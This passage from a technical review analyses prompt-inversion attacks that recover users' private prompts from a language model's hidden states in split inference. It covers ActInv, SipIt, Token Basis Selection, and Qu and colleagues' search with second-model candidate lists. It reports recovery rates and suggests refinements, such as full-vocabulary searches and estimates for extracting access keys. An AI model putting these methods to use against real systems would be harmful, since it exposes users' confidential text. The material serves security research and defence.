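The evidence on what shrinks these gaps is mixed. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance levels off as prompts get longer and increases when the weights are quantised. They write that quantisation more than doubles this distance, but their figures for 4 bits show increases of only 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 54% for Mistral-7B. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but finds that worst-case separation can shrink substantially with longer contexts and aggressive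 quantisation.

The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. The second study uses a co-Lipschitz constant, which compares the distance between two states with the distance between the prompts that produced them. Raw distances can grow simply because the state vectors get longer, which may explain part of the increase with depth in the table.

### From token sequences to free vectors

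Fan and colleagues argue for ActInv roughly as follows:

1. Different token sequences give different hidden states.
2. So if two inputs give identical hidden states, the inputs are identical.
3. ActInv adjusts its input vectors until their hidden states match the observed ones. Under ideal conditions, it should therefore recover the whole prompt perfectly.

The first step is the theorem, which also applies to the few layers that the client runs, since these form a shorter transformer. The second step is valid if both inputs are token sequences. But ActInv compares a token sequence with a set of free vectors, and almost none of the vectors it could choose are token embeddings. SipIt's gradient search also uses a free vector, but only to decide which token to test next. Nikolaou and colleagues state that their guarantees are for tokens.

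The toy model shows what can go wrong. When $a = 3$, $f(v) = v^3 - 3v$. If the secret token is 2, the attacker observes $f(2) = 2$ and looks for a $v$ that gives the same state.

| Input $v$ | State $f(v)$ | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (right token) | 2 | 0 |
| −1.5 (wrong token) | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 (wrong token) | −1.375 | 3.375 |
| −1 (no token) | 2 | 0 |

All three tokens have different states, as the theorem requires. An attacker who starts at −1.5 and reduces the squared difference by gradient descent moves steadily towards −1. After 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the search is at about −1.026, where the state is 1.998. The loss is almost zero, but the nearest token is still −1.5. A start at 0.5 also leads to −1, so it returns the same token. Only a start above 1 leads to the right token.

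A discrete check exposes the error immediately, since $f(-1.5)$ is 1.125 and not 2.

This failure doesn't depend on a special choice of weight. For any $a \ge 3$, the points $-1 \pm \sqrt{a - 3}$ give the same state as the token 2, whereas two tokens collide at only three values of $a$. The argument that rules out token collisions in practice therefore doesn't rule out false solutions at vectors that aren't tokens.

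*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same point about real models. An input generated to match a model's outputs need not resemble the original, and language models are invertible only if we restrict the allowed inputs. Qu and colleagues found such false solutions in Llama.

The third step has two further problems. First, a search can get stuck before the loss reaches zero, and the theorem has no bearing on whether this happens. Second, a cosine distance of zero means that two states point in the same direction, but they can still differ in length. This second gap is probably easy to close for token sequences, because the same kind of proof should show that different sequences produce states with different directions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches a similar extension to next-token probabilities.

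### Why the joint search works anyway

ActInv nevertheless recovered nearly every token through five blocks, so false solutions can't have been much of an obstacle there. A likely reason is the residual connection. Each part of a transformer block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so the block as a whole computes $x + g(x)$ for some correction $g$. Suppose that for some $\lambda < 1$ and all inputs,

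$$\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The block is injective for all vectors, not just for tokens. Two different inputs could give the same output only if the difference between their corrections exactly cancelled the difference between the inputs, and the corrections always differ by less than the inputs do. The toy model breaks this condition. Its state is $v + (v^3 - 4v)$, and at $v = -1$ the correction has a slope of −1, which cancels the slope of $v$.

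The same condition limits how much errors can grow when the attacker works backwards. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a small mismatch in a block's output corresponds to an error at most twice as large in its input. The error can therefore grow by a factor of at most 32 over five blocks, but the limit over 60 blocks is about $10^{18}$. Real errors should grow much more slowly, but ActInv does get worse with depth. On Qwen3-0.6B, with half the entries in the states set to zero as a defence, its recall on AlpacaEval fell from 98.9% when it worked back through two blocks to 69.8% with seven.

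This explanation is plausible but untested, and it depends on how large $\lambda$ is in real models. Fan and colleagues measured a related quantity, the Perturbation Amplification Factor, which estimates how far a small change in a layer's output moves the recovered input. They left out residual connections, so the measurement describes the separate parts of a block, not the whole block.

They tested the factor by bypassing one layer at a time and rerunning ActInv. They predicted that bypassing a layer with a high factor would help the attack, so the factor should correlate positively with ROUGE-L. The correlations they report for four models are all negative, from −0.59 to −0.81, yet they present these as support. Unless the sign is a reporting error, the results contradict their prediction.

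### Unique, separated and findable

Exact recovery needs a unique answer, a hidden state far enough from those of other candidates to withstand noise, and a search that can reach the answer. Even in the toy model, the first condition can hold while the other two fail. If the right token is moved from 2 to 1.9, the target becomes 1.159. The token −1.5 still has a different state, 1.125, but the gap is only 0.034, so noise of more than 0.017 could make the wrong token the closer match. A free search starting from −1.5 would hardly move, because it would meet a false solution at −1.491.

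The last hidden state of a long prompt may determine the prompt even though the attacker has no efficient way to find it. Słowikowski and Majewski write that injectivity means there is a single correct answer, and that the hard part is computing it efficiently.

Even when the attacker has every state, the kind of text may affect how long the search takes. On 100-token prompts for GPT-2, SipIt took an average of 107 seconds for random tokens, 129 for Wikipedia and 146 for text like GPT-2's training data. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives weaker gradients, but the times varied so much within each group that the differences may be due to chance.

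An attacker using ActInv can still rely on the theorem when checking the recovered tokens at the end. The recovered and original prompts are both token sequences, so if their states match within the noise margin, the recovered prompt is correct.

If the states don't match, the attacker knows the answer is wrong but not how to fix it. In the original toy example, the right token is the farthest of the three from −1, so even checking the two nearest tokens would miss it. The attacker would have to test the whole vocabulary or start the search again from somewhere else.

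## Searching in a basis of the embedding space

ActInv inverted at most seven blocks, and its accuracy was already falling at that depth. Dong and colleagues inverted up to all 32 layers of Llama-2 with two white-box methods. Embedding Recovery, meant for shallow layers, is a direct search like ActInv. Token Basis Selection (TBS), meant for deep layers, represents each input vector as a weighted sum of a fixed set of vectors and optimises the weights. Both need the hidden state at every position, so neither works on the last state alone, as *Rep2Text* (2025) notes.

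### Embedding Recovery

Embedding Recovery follows the same steps as ActInv with different settings. It starts $\hat e$ at all zeros instead of at real embeddings, and by default it compares hidden states by mean squared error instead of cosine distance. It runs for 50,000 updates by default, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the variables slightly at each step. It then takes the $\hat e$ with the lowest loss and projects each row to a token by cosine similarity.

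The loss is the mismatch with the observed states plus an optional penalty:

$$L = \operatorname{Dist}(F(\hat e), A) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\phi \left\lVert \overline{\phi(\hat e)} - \overline{\phi(E)} \right\rVert_2.$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network with random weights, and the bars denote averages over random batches of optimised vectors and real embeddings. The penalty pushes the vectors to resemble real embeddings as a group, but it doesn't pull any single vector towards a token. It is off by default ($\lambda = 0$).

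Dong and colleagues added the penalty because their optimised vectors were longer than real embeddings and projected to the wrong tokens. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors must also have pointed in the wrong directions.

### Token Basis Selection

TBS begins with a singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, $E = P S Q^\top$. The $d$ columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, called singular vectors. They are ordered by how strongly the embeddings extend along them. TBS stacks $d$ perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of a matrix $B$ and writes the input vector at position $i$ as

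$$\hat e_i = \alpha \arctan(w_i B), \qquad \alpha = 5/\pi,$$

where $w_i$ is a list of $d$ coefficients. The arctan acts on each entry separately and keeps it between −2.5 and 2.5.

1. Compute the decomposition and choose $B$.
2. Set every coefficient to $1/d$.
3. Build $\hat e$ from the coefficients, run it through the layers and compute the same loss as before.
4. Update the coefficients with AdamW.
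5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the coefficients with the lowest loss.
6. Build $\hat e$ one last time and project it to tokens by cosine similarity.

There are two choices of $B$. The "singular basis" consists of the columns of $Q$. The default, which Dong and colleagues call the "unbiased basis", consists of its rows. The rows are also perpendicular unit vectors, but they have no particular relation to the embeddings. They are preferred because the embeddings project onto them more evenly, whereas particular groups of tokens have larger projections onto some singular vectors. By default, then, TBS uses the decomposition only to produce an effectively arbitrary rotation.

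### Results on Llama-2

Dong and colleagues tested both methods on 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. The softmax search recovered nothing, even at layer 2.

| Method | Layer | F1 | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 52.6% |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 87.9 | 72.9 | 6.1% |
| Embedding Recovery | 16 | 7.6 | not given | not given |
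| TBS | 8 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 48.2% |
| TBS | 16 | 69.1 | 59.9 | 31.7% |
| TBS | 24 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 27.4% |
| TBS | 32 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 4.0% |

The layer-16 result for Embedding Recovery comes from a random subset of 200 prompts, but the difference from TBS is so large that the smaller sample hardly matters.

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery had the higher F1, but TBS recovered eight times as many prompts exactly. If F1 is an average over prompts, the prompts that each method didn't recover exactly averaged about 66 for TBS and 87 for Embedding Recovery. TBS therefore tended either to recover a prompt exactly or to get much of it wrong.

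TBS did worse at layer 16 than at layer 24, which is odd if inversion gets harder with depth. The layer-16 reconstructions had tokens from other languages, such as Russian and Korean, in place of many English words. The search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 and about 30,000 at layer 24. A lower learning rate didn't help, and Dong and colleagues don't identify the cause.

### Long prompts and a larger model

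Inversion from the middle layer worked much better in Llama-3-8B. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets and inverted them from layer 16 of 32. With cosine distance and a learning rate of 0.0001, TBS reached an F1 of 97.9 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of coding problems. The longest medical prompt had 4,112 tokens, and its F1 was 86.9.

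In one 384-token question, the first error was at "friend" in "ex-boyfriend". TBS returned the token "boyfriend" instead, so the text read "ex-boy boyfriend". The right token was the third closest to the optimised vector, and every earlier token was correct, so testing the three closest tokens would have found it. Dong and colleagues suggest a beam search, which would keep several candidate sequences, but they didn't try one.

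They also ran TBS on Llama-3.3-70B, which took seven times as long and ten times as much memory as the 8-billion-parameter model. On mental-health questions, F1 was 88.3, compared with 78.5 for the smaller model at the same settings. They suggest that wider hidden states retain more information, but the larger model's score has a standard error of 5.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The search diverged on one of the four prompts whose loss curves they show, and F1 on that prompt was 72.9.

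TBS depends heavily on having the right weights. When Dong and colleagues attacked a medical fine-tune of Llama-3 using the original Llama-3 weights, F1 on the mental-health questions was 32.1, compared with 90.6 when the weights matched. They then trained their copy to reproduce the hidden states the target produced for their own prompts, which raised F1 to 43.4. When the target was Llama-3.1, the same training raised F1 only from 27.5 to 30.8. With the singular basis, F1 on the medical model before this training was even lower, at 14.8.

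### Is the vocabulary restricted?

Fan and colleagues describe TBS as a search over a "restricted vocabulary subspace", in contrast to ActInv. This is misleading because any $d$ perpendicular vectors in a $d$-dimensional space span the whole space. The coefficients can therefore produce every direction that a direct search can. The last step also compares each vector with every token in the vocabulary.

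TBS searches using all 4,096 of Llama-3's singular vectors. Using only some of them, say the first 1,000, would miss any part of an embedding that lay outside their span. The only limit on the search is the arctan's bound of 2.5, which is about 100 times the size of a typical entry in Llama-7B's embeddings (0.025, according to Qu and colleagues).

The idea of a smaller search probably comes from Dong and colleagues' comparison of TBS with the softmax search. For each position in a Llama-3 prompt, the softmax search adjusts 128,000 scores and TBS adjusts 4,096 coefficients, about 30 times fewer. But a direct search also adjusts 4,096 numbers, so the reduction can't explain why TBS succeeded at layer 16, where Embedding Recovery failed.

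A basis does not help in every setting, either. Fan and colleagues compared TBS with ActInv on Qwen3-8B, inverting five blocks. ActInv averaged 99.5% for precision and recall and TBS averaged 88.3%, with each taking just over seven minutes per prompt. A direct search can therefore beat TBS, although this was a harsh test because its designers recommend Embedding Recovery for shallow layers.

### Gradient explosion

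Dong and colleagues have another explanation for the success of TBS. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input contains one factor for each layer:

$$\nabla_{\hat e} L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_l^\top\, \nabla_{F(\hat e)} L,$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$. If each factor lengthens the gradient, its length grows exponentially with depth. This is gradient explosion. They measured gradients of about $10^{12}$ for Embedding Recovery at layer 8, which is what eight factors of 32 would give. For TBS, the gradients at deep layers stayed close to those at shallow ones.

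They attribute the difference partly to the basis's small entries, but a rotation preserves a gradient's length, so it can't shrink a gradient of $10^{12}$. In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, each entry is only about 1/64, but each coefficient's gradient is a sum of 4,096 products, and the total length stays the same. For example, the two-dimensional gradient $g = (3, 4)$ has length 5. In the basis $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the gradients of the two coefficients are about 4.95 and 0.71, and their combined length is again 5.

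### The arctan

Their appendix gives more weight to the arctan, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + u^2},$$

where $u$ is the corresponding entry of $w_i B$. The factor falls towards zero as $u$ grows, so it could in principle damp large gradients. At the size of real embeddings it hardly changes. For an entry of 0.025, it is within 0.03% of $\alpha$, or about 1.59. To halve it, the entry would have to reach 1.25, fifty times the typical size.

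The arctan therefore makes gradients slightly larger in the region where the answer lies. Adam mostly cancels out a constant factor like this, so the main effect is that each step moves the input vector 1.59 times as far. The bound might still help by stopping a vector that had begun to diverge, but Dong and colleagues don't report a run without the arctan.

### Adam and the choice of coordinates

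Plain gradient descent takes the same path in any basis of perpendicular unit vectors, but Adam doesn't, because it scales the step for each variable separately. Its first step changes every variable by about the same amount $\gamma$, whatever the size of its gradient. For example, if $g = (3, 4)$, the first step of a direct search moves the vector by about $(-\gamma, -\gamma)$. In the rotated basis, Adam changes each of the two coefficients by about $-\gamma$, which moves the vector by about $(0, -1.41\gamma)$ instead.

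The best evidence that this matters is a comparison of the two bases on Llama-3-8B. The table gives F1, and the last column shows the effect of adding the penalty to the default basis.

| Prompts | Learning rate | Unbiased basis | Singular basis | Unbiased basis with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.0005 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 |
| Mental health | 0.0001 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Coding | 0.0005 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 54.7 |
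| Coding | 0.0001 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 72.5 |

At the higher learning rate, changing the basis raised F1 by 16 points on one dataset and 31 on the other. Both bases span the same space and give gradients of the same length. The two searches differ only in the coordinates Adam uses and the direction of the tiny starting vector, so the coordinates probably account for most of the gain. This may be because the singular vectors separate directions that need different step sizes.

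At the lower learning rate, the singular basis made little difference, although Dong and colleagues write that it can help regardless of learning rate. The penalty had a smaller effect, slightly positive at the higher rate and slightly negative at the lower one.

This doesn't settle why TBS beat Embedding Recovery on Llama-2, because those tests used the default basis. An arbitrary rotation of the model's own coordinates could help or hurt Adam, and there is no obvious reason to expect a gain as large as the one at layer 16.

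### The starting point

Embedding Recovery and TBS also start from different initial guesses. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Gu, Ye and Liu tried to recover both prompt and response from split models whose client-side layers had been fine-tuned, knowing only the original weights. On Llama-3-8B and the Dolly dataset, the same kind of embedding search scored between 0.32 and 0.78 out of 1, depending on how they produced the initial guess. Some of this gap reflects how good the guesses were before the search. On medical text, their best initial guess scored 0.707 both before and after the search.

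The starting points of Embedding Recovery and TBS contain no information about the prompt, so they can differ only in how easily the search can leave them. The explanation below is an untested inference from Llama's architecture, and none of these papers proposes it.

Llama normalises its hidden states before each attention and feed-forward part. Apart from a fixed scale for each entry, the operation is

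$$\operatorname{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$. A small change in the direction of $x$ grows by a factor of one over the square root. This factor, the slope, is largest at zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the slopes at various starting points are as follows.

| Starting point | Typical entry | Slope |
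|---|---|---|
| Zero (Embedding Recovery) | 0 | 316 |
| Coefficients of $1/d$ (TBS) | 0.0004 | 314 |
| A real token's embedding | 0.025 | 40 |
| Standard normal noise | 1 | 1 |

The first normalisation is equally steep for Embedding Recovery and TBS, but the two methods differ from the second block onwards. Embedding Recovery starts from exact zeros, which stay zero because Llama's layers have no bias terms, so every block operates at its steepest point. If each block multiplies the gradient's norm by 32, eight blocks produce the $10^{12}$ that Dong and colleagues measured. TBS starts slightly away from zero. If the first block amplifies its input by the same factor, the entries reaching the second block are about 0.012, where the slope has dropped to about 80, so the amplification fades instead of compounding.

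Embedding Recovery leaves zero after a single update, but a very large first gradient would keep Adam's steps small long afterwards. With Adam's usual settings, the running average of squared gradients loses only 0.1% per step. If the first gradient were $10^{12}$ times as large as the later ones, steps would stay below their normal size for about 48,000 of the 50,000 updates. At layer 8, that would leave a few thousand useful steps at the end, enough to get close to most tokens but perhaps not to refine them, which fits an F1 of 87.9 with few exact matches. At layer 16, the first gradient would be far larger, and steps would not return to their normal size before the search ended.

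Other results are consistent with this explanation:

- Qu and colleagues, who started from uniform random numbers, found gradients of at most about 5 on Llama-7B, which has the same basic design as the Llama-2 model. Depth alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the explosion.
- Zeros were a good starting point for Słowikowski and Majewski, but GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding and has bias terms, so a zero embedding doesn't produce a zero input there.
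- Dong and colleagues tried starting TBS from standard normal noise, and it converged more slowly and gave worse results. Such vectors are much longer than real embeddings, so the slope is low and the search has a long way to go.

The inference depends on when the gradients were so large, and Dong and colleagues don't state the step at which they measured them. If the gradients stayed near $10^{12}$ throughout the run, a bad first step can't be the whole explanation. Swapping the two starting points would settle whether starting at zero is the problem. If it is, Embedding Recovery should work at layer 16 when it starts from TBS's initial vector, and TBS should fail when its coefficients start at zero.

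## Choosing tokens with the help of a second language model

TBS changes the coordinates of the search, but it still projects each vector to its nearest token at the end. In March 2025, Qu and colleagues published an attack on deep layers that keeps the direct search but adds a penalty to the objective to hold the vectors near real embeddings. After the search, the attacker chooses tokens from left to right, each from a short list that comes partly from a second language model.

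### Keeping the vectors near real tokens

The penalty is meant to avoid false minima, which are input vectors that lie far from the true embeddings but nearly reproduce the observed states. Qu and colleagues attribute these minima to the strong non-linearity of many stacked layers. Dong and colleagues also blamed local minima when their direct search failed at layer 16, although a bad starting point could explain that failure too.

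Ideally, the attacker would penalise the distance to the true embeddings:

$$\min_{\hat e} \lVert F(\hat e) - A \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat e - E(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The attacker can't compute this because $E(x)$ is the secret. But each $x_i$ is a token in the vocabulary, so its embedding can't be closer to $\hat e_i$ than the nearest embedding is:

$$\min_{v \in V} \lVert \hat e_i - E_v \rVert_2^2 \le \lVert \hat e_i - E_{x_i} \rVert_2^2.$$

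The left side is a lower bound that the attacker can compute. Adding it up over all positions and putting it in place of the unknown distance gives

$$\min_{\hat e} \lVert F(\hat e) - A \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{v \in V} \lVert \hat e_i - E_v \rVert_2^2.$$

The true distance can be large even when its lower bound is small. The penalty is zero at the embeddings of every possible prompt, so it favours vectors near some token, which may not be the right one.

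In the toy model with the state $v^3 - 3v$, the penalty makes the false solution recognisable but doesn't lead the search away from it. The right token is 2, but a plain search from −1.5 ends near the false solution at −1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search ends near −1.12, and the nearest token is still −1.5. The loss is now about 0.016, while the right token has a loss of exactly zero.

In a real model, the penalty probably helps most in directions that barely affect the layers' output. The mismatch with $A$ gives almost no gradient there, so a search without the penalty leaves the vector close to its random starting value, while the penalty pulls it towards the nearest token. Qu and colleagues use plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so where the mismatch has no influence, each step multiplies the distance to the nearest token by $1 - 0.2\lambda$. That distance halves every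 34 steps when $\lambda = 0.1$ and about every 350 steps when $\lambda = 0.01$.

Too strong a penalty would fix the vectors to tokens near the starting point before the hidden states have had much effect. In their tests, accuracy rose as $\lambda$ increased from zero and then fell. They suggest a similar reason, that the search concentrates on the penalty too early. However, the largest value they tested was 0.01, while their stated default for the main experiments is 0.1. One of these figures may be a misprint, so anyone repeating the attack should tune $\lambda$ themselves.

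After every step, the algorithm also clips coordinate $j$ of each vector to the range between the smallest and largest values in column $j$ of $E$. This can't exclude the right answer, and it immediately removes extreme values left over from the random start. The paper's text describes the method correctly, but its pseudocode swaps the two bounds, which would set every coordinate to its maximum, and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it.

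### Choosing from twenty candidates

After 2,000 steps, the attacker has one optimised vector per position and turns them into tokens from left to right:

1. List the ten tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the optimised vector.
2. Give the tokens recovered so far to Llama-7B, and list the ten tokens it considers most likely to come next. Skip this step at the first position, where there is nothing to predict from.
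3. Run the recovered prefix followed by each listed token through the layers, and measure the distance between the resulting state and the observed one.
4. Commit to the token with the smallest distance.

Thomas and colleagues also use a language model to propose tokens, but they accept the first candidate within a threshold. The method described here has no threshold, so the attacker always commits to one of the listed tokens, even if none fits well.

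If the candidate set were the whole vocabulary, this procedure would recover the prompt exactly, as long as no two tokens give the same state after the same prefix. The right token always has a distance of zero, so the attacker could choose a wrong token only if its distance were also zero.

Qu and colleagues write that the full search recovers the prompt perfectly, but their theorem doesn't rule out a tie between tokens. It shows that the token that best matches $A_j$ also gives the best match to the first $j$ states together, because under causal attention the earlier states don't depend on that token. The injectivity theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues published seven months later makes a tie very unlikely.

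The short list reduces the work from 32,000 checks per position to at most 20, but the attacker can recover a token only if it is on the list.

### Results on 60 layers

In the main experiment, the attacker inverted 60 layers of Llama-65B and recovered 88.4% of the tokens in 150 airline reviews. The best of the three earlier methods tested, a trained text generator designed for sentence embeddings, recovered 22.8%. That is a weak baseline, because even a plain direct search with nearest-neighbour projection did better.

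They tested both parts of the attack separately. The last column is the share of names and other key terms with every token right.

| Search | Choice of token | Token accuracy | BLEU | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nearest token | 38.5% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| With penalty and clipping | Nearest token | 54.9% | 49.6% | 19.0% |
| Plain | Best of up to 20 candidates | 65.1% | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| With penalty and clipping | Best of up to 20 candidates | 88.4% | 84.3% | 66.1% |

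The candidate lists helped more than the penalty, and each helped more when combined with the other. The penalty and clipping added 16 percentage points with nearest-neighbour projection and 23 with the candidate lists. A better search brings more true tokens into the list of ten, including many that nearest-neighbour projection would miss.

Accuracy fell slowly with depth, from 93.2% at 16 layers to 87.5% at 64. With 60 layers, the attack recovered 92.0% of tokens from medical text and 90.5% from summaries of court cases. On airline reviews, it recovered 92.8% from Llama-2-70B and 88.9% from OPT-66B, an older open model from Meta. OPT uses a different tokeniser from Llama-7B, and Qu and colleagues don't explain how they matched the two vocabularies.

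Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, later ran the attack on four layers of Mistral-7B and two Llama-2 models, using the same three kinds of text. Without a defence, it recovered between 84.6% and 95.1% of tokens. These rates are no better than the original ones for many more layers, perhaps because the models are smaller or because the attack's settings didn't suit them.

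The penalty and the second language model may be unnecessary at shallow depths. When Fan and colleagues inverted five blocks of Qwen3-8B, this attack scored 98.5% (the average of precision and recall), and ActInv, which uses neither, scored 99.5%. ActInv was also faster, taking 7.2 minutes per prompt compared with 9.6.

Whether ActInv would still work through 60 layers is unknown. The plain search in the first row of the table is the closest comparison, but its starting point and optimiser differ from ActInv's. A better starting point or optimiser might therefore have given the plain search some of the improvement seen with the penalty.

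### Why the two lists work well together

Qu and colleagues found the true token among the ten nearest tokens at 69.4% of positions, among Llama-7B's ten candidates at 30.2%, and in at least one of the two lists at 89.5%. The table is derived from these three figures.

| | In Llama-7B's list | Not in Llama-7B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Among the ten nearest tokens | 10.1% | 59.3% |
| Not among the ten nearest | 20.1% | 10.5% |

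Llama-7B's list contained the true token about 66% of the time when the embedding list missed it, but only 15% of the time when the embedding list also had it. If the two lists had been independent, they would together have covered about 79% of positions instead of 89.5%.

Their explanation is that words such as "of" and punctuation marks carry little meaning, so they are easily confused with other tokens in the embedding space. Słowikowski and Majewski give a similar reason for the errors on common words in GPT-2. A language model can easily predict these words because grammar nearly determines them. After "violation", for example, "of" is a likely next word. Names and numbers are hard to predict, but the embedding list is more likely to contain them.

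The hidden states distinguish "of" from other tokens well enough. When the true token was in either list, the discrete check chose it 99.2% of the time. The difficulty is getting the optimised vector close enough to the right embedding, and using a guess from Llama-7B avoids that step.

However, the 30.2% is surprisingly low. On ordinary English, a model like Llama-7B usually has the next token among its top ten predictions well over half the time. Mistakes in the recovered prefix would make its predictions worse, but probably not by this much when most of the prefix is right. The figures agree with the rest of the results, but the lists may complement each other less well than the table suggests.

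Using only Llama-7B's list gave low accuracy. Using only the embedding list can't give more than 69.4%, since the attacker fixes that list before choosing any tokens. Increasing either list from 10 to 20 tokens made almost no difference, so the optimised vector seems to land either close to the right token or far from it. By contrast, Słowikowski and Majewski's attack on GPT-2 needed thousands of candidates to reach its highest accuracy.

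### Tokens outside both lists

Almost all the attacker's errors occurred because neither list contained the true token, which was the case at 10.5% of positions. At another 0.7% of positions, a list contained the true token but the attacker chose a different one.

Recovering passwords, access keys and rare names depends on the embedding list, because Llama-7B is unlikely to guess them. Based on the table, the embedding list contained 85% of the tokens missing from Llama-7B's list. If this rate held for each token of an eight-token access key, and the misses were independent, the attacker would have all eight tokens available for about 27% of keys. However, the 85% comes from unpredictable words in an airline review, and the rate may be different for random strings.

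The attack recovered 66.1% of names and key terms in the airline reviews, compared with 96.7% in the medical text and 95.7% in the court cases, although token accuracy differed by less than four percentage points across the three. Airline reviews may be harder because they contain flight numbers and other codes, whereas legal and medical texts repeat standard terms.

The language model can also make errors harder to see. If the true token is not among the candidates, half of them are words that would read naturally there. In a court summary, the attack returned "Article 1 or Protocol No. 1" where the original had "of", a mistake that a reader could easily miss.

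If the discrete checks show that no candidate fits, the attacker could search the rest of the vocabulary at that position. This seems feasible for an attacker with no deadline, although Qu and colleagues consider a full search intractable. The 60 layers contain about 49 billion weights, so one check takes roughly 100 billion operations if the attacker stores the keys and values of the prefix. Checking all 32,000 tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or ten seconds at the peak speed of an A100.

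If a full search takes 30 seconds in practice and the lists fail at 16 positions in a 150-token prompt, these searches would add about eight minutes. With exact hidden states, they would correct every error.

### How far a wrong token harms later ones

Qu and colleagues print two reconstructions, and in both the worst errors come at the start. The airline review begins "I was on JP650 the evening departure to Istanbul", which the attack turned into "I on pp250: evening:" followed by the name of the city. The last mistake is at the thirteenth word of the original, and the remaining hundred or so words are correct. In the court summary, the attack replaced "Violation of Article" with "iunction and the", then recovered the rest with a few small errors.

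A wrong token changes the keys and values that all later positions attend to. Even the right token at a later position then gives a state that differs from the observed one by some distance $s$. The right token's state is still the nearest to the observed state if every other candidate's state, computed after the same faulty prefix, is more than $2s$ away from the right token's state. This is the half-gap rule from SipIt's robustness theorem, applied to at most 19 other candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. SipIt with a small tolerance would reject every token here, but choosing the nearest of a few candidates can still succeed.

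Wrong tokens seem to do little harm to later choices, even though most positions have at least one error before them (a 150-token prompt would contain about 17 wrong tokens on average). If they did no harm, the attack should recover about $0.895 \times 0.992$, or 88.8%, of tokens. It recovered 88.4%.

Errors spread much further in the attack by Słowikowski and Majewski. About 3% to 5% of their token choices were wrong before the first mistake in a prompt, compared with at least 29% after it. This is probably because they search for each vector after committing to the previous tokens, so a wrong token also misdirects the next search. Qu and colleagues finish the continuous search before choosing any token, so a mistake can affect only Llama-7B's guesses and the discrete checks, not the embedding lists.

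This explains why the method recovers the airline review, but not why all the errors are at the start. One reason may be that Llama-7B can't help with the first token and has little text to work with for the next few. The opening also contains a flight number, a city and a date, which may be hard to predict. An early wrong token may also affect the hidden state more, because the state at position 5 draws on only five tokens, while the state at position 100 draws on a hundred.

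Słowikowski and Majewski found the opposite pattern in the continuous search itself, which converged fastest at the first position and became steadily harder at later ones. However, their prompts had only ten tokens, and the search at each position depended on the tokens already chosen.

Two printed examples are too few to settle the question. A researcher could correct the first wrong token by hand and run the left-to-right pass again with the same optimised vectors. Any later error that disappeared would have been caused by the first one. Plotting accuracy by position over all 150 reviews would show whether the opening is usually the least accurate part.

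### When some of the weights are unknown

The attack so far needs all the weights of the layers it inverts. Qu and colleagues also tested a grey-box version for models fine-tuned with LoRA, in which the attacker estimates the prompt and the corrections in turn:

1. Set all unknown corrections to zero, which leaves the public base model.
2. Run the full white-box attack with these weights.
3. Hold the recovered prompt fixed, and adjust the corrections by gradient descent so that the prompt gives states closer to the observed ones.
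4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five rounds, and return the last prompt.

This recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a chat model built on Llama-65B, three percentage points less than from Llama-65B itself when the weights were known. It recovered 90.5% from a medical model and 89.9% from a general assistant, both with 30 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues describe all three tests as inverting 60 layers, but the 30-billion-parameter Llama has only 60 layers in total, so the last of four participants would have 45 to invert.

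It isn't clear how much the estimated corrections contributed. Write a LoRA correction as $\Delta W = UR$, where $U$ and $R$ are its two thin matrices. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta W$, the gradients for the two matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = G R^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R} = U^\top G.$$

Qu and colleagues write that both matrices start at zero. If so, both gradients are zero and step 3 never changes anything, so the attack would be the same as the white-box attack with the base model's weights. LoRA normally starts with only one of the two matrices at zero, and they may have done the same. They don't report the accuracy after the first round, so it is unclear how much the later rounds added.

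Even with a suitable start, one prompt provides little information about the corrections. At rank 64, a common choice, the correction to a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about a million adjustable numbers. A 150-token prompt gives about 1.2 million observed numbers, but the attacker has to estimate corrections in dozens of layers, so many corrections would fit, including some that make a wrong prompt look right. An attacker who collected many prompts from the same client could fit one set of corrections to all of them, since the client's weights don't change between prompts.

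The base weights alone may be good enough if the fine-tuning was light. The discrete check works as long as the right token is the closest of about 20 candidates, so it can tolerate a moderate mismatch in weights, as it does errors in the prefix. TBS has no such check, and it did far worse when Dong and colleagues used the original Llama-3 weights against a medical fine-tune. This doesn't show that the check is responsible, because the two attacks differ in many other ways and the medical fine-tune may have changed the weights more.

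## Trained models that predict the prompt directly

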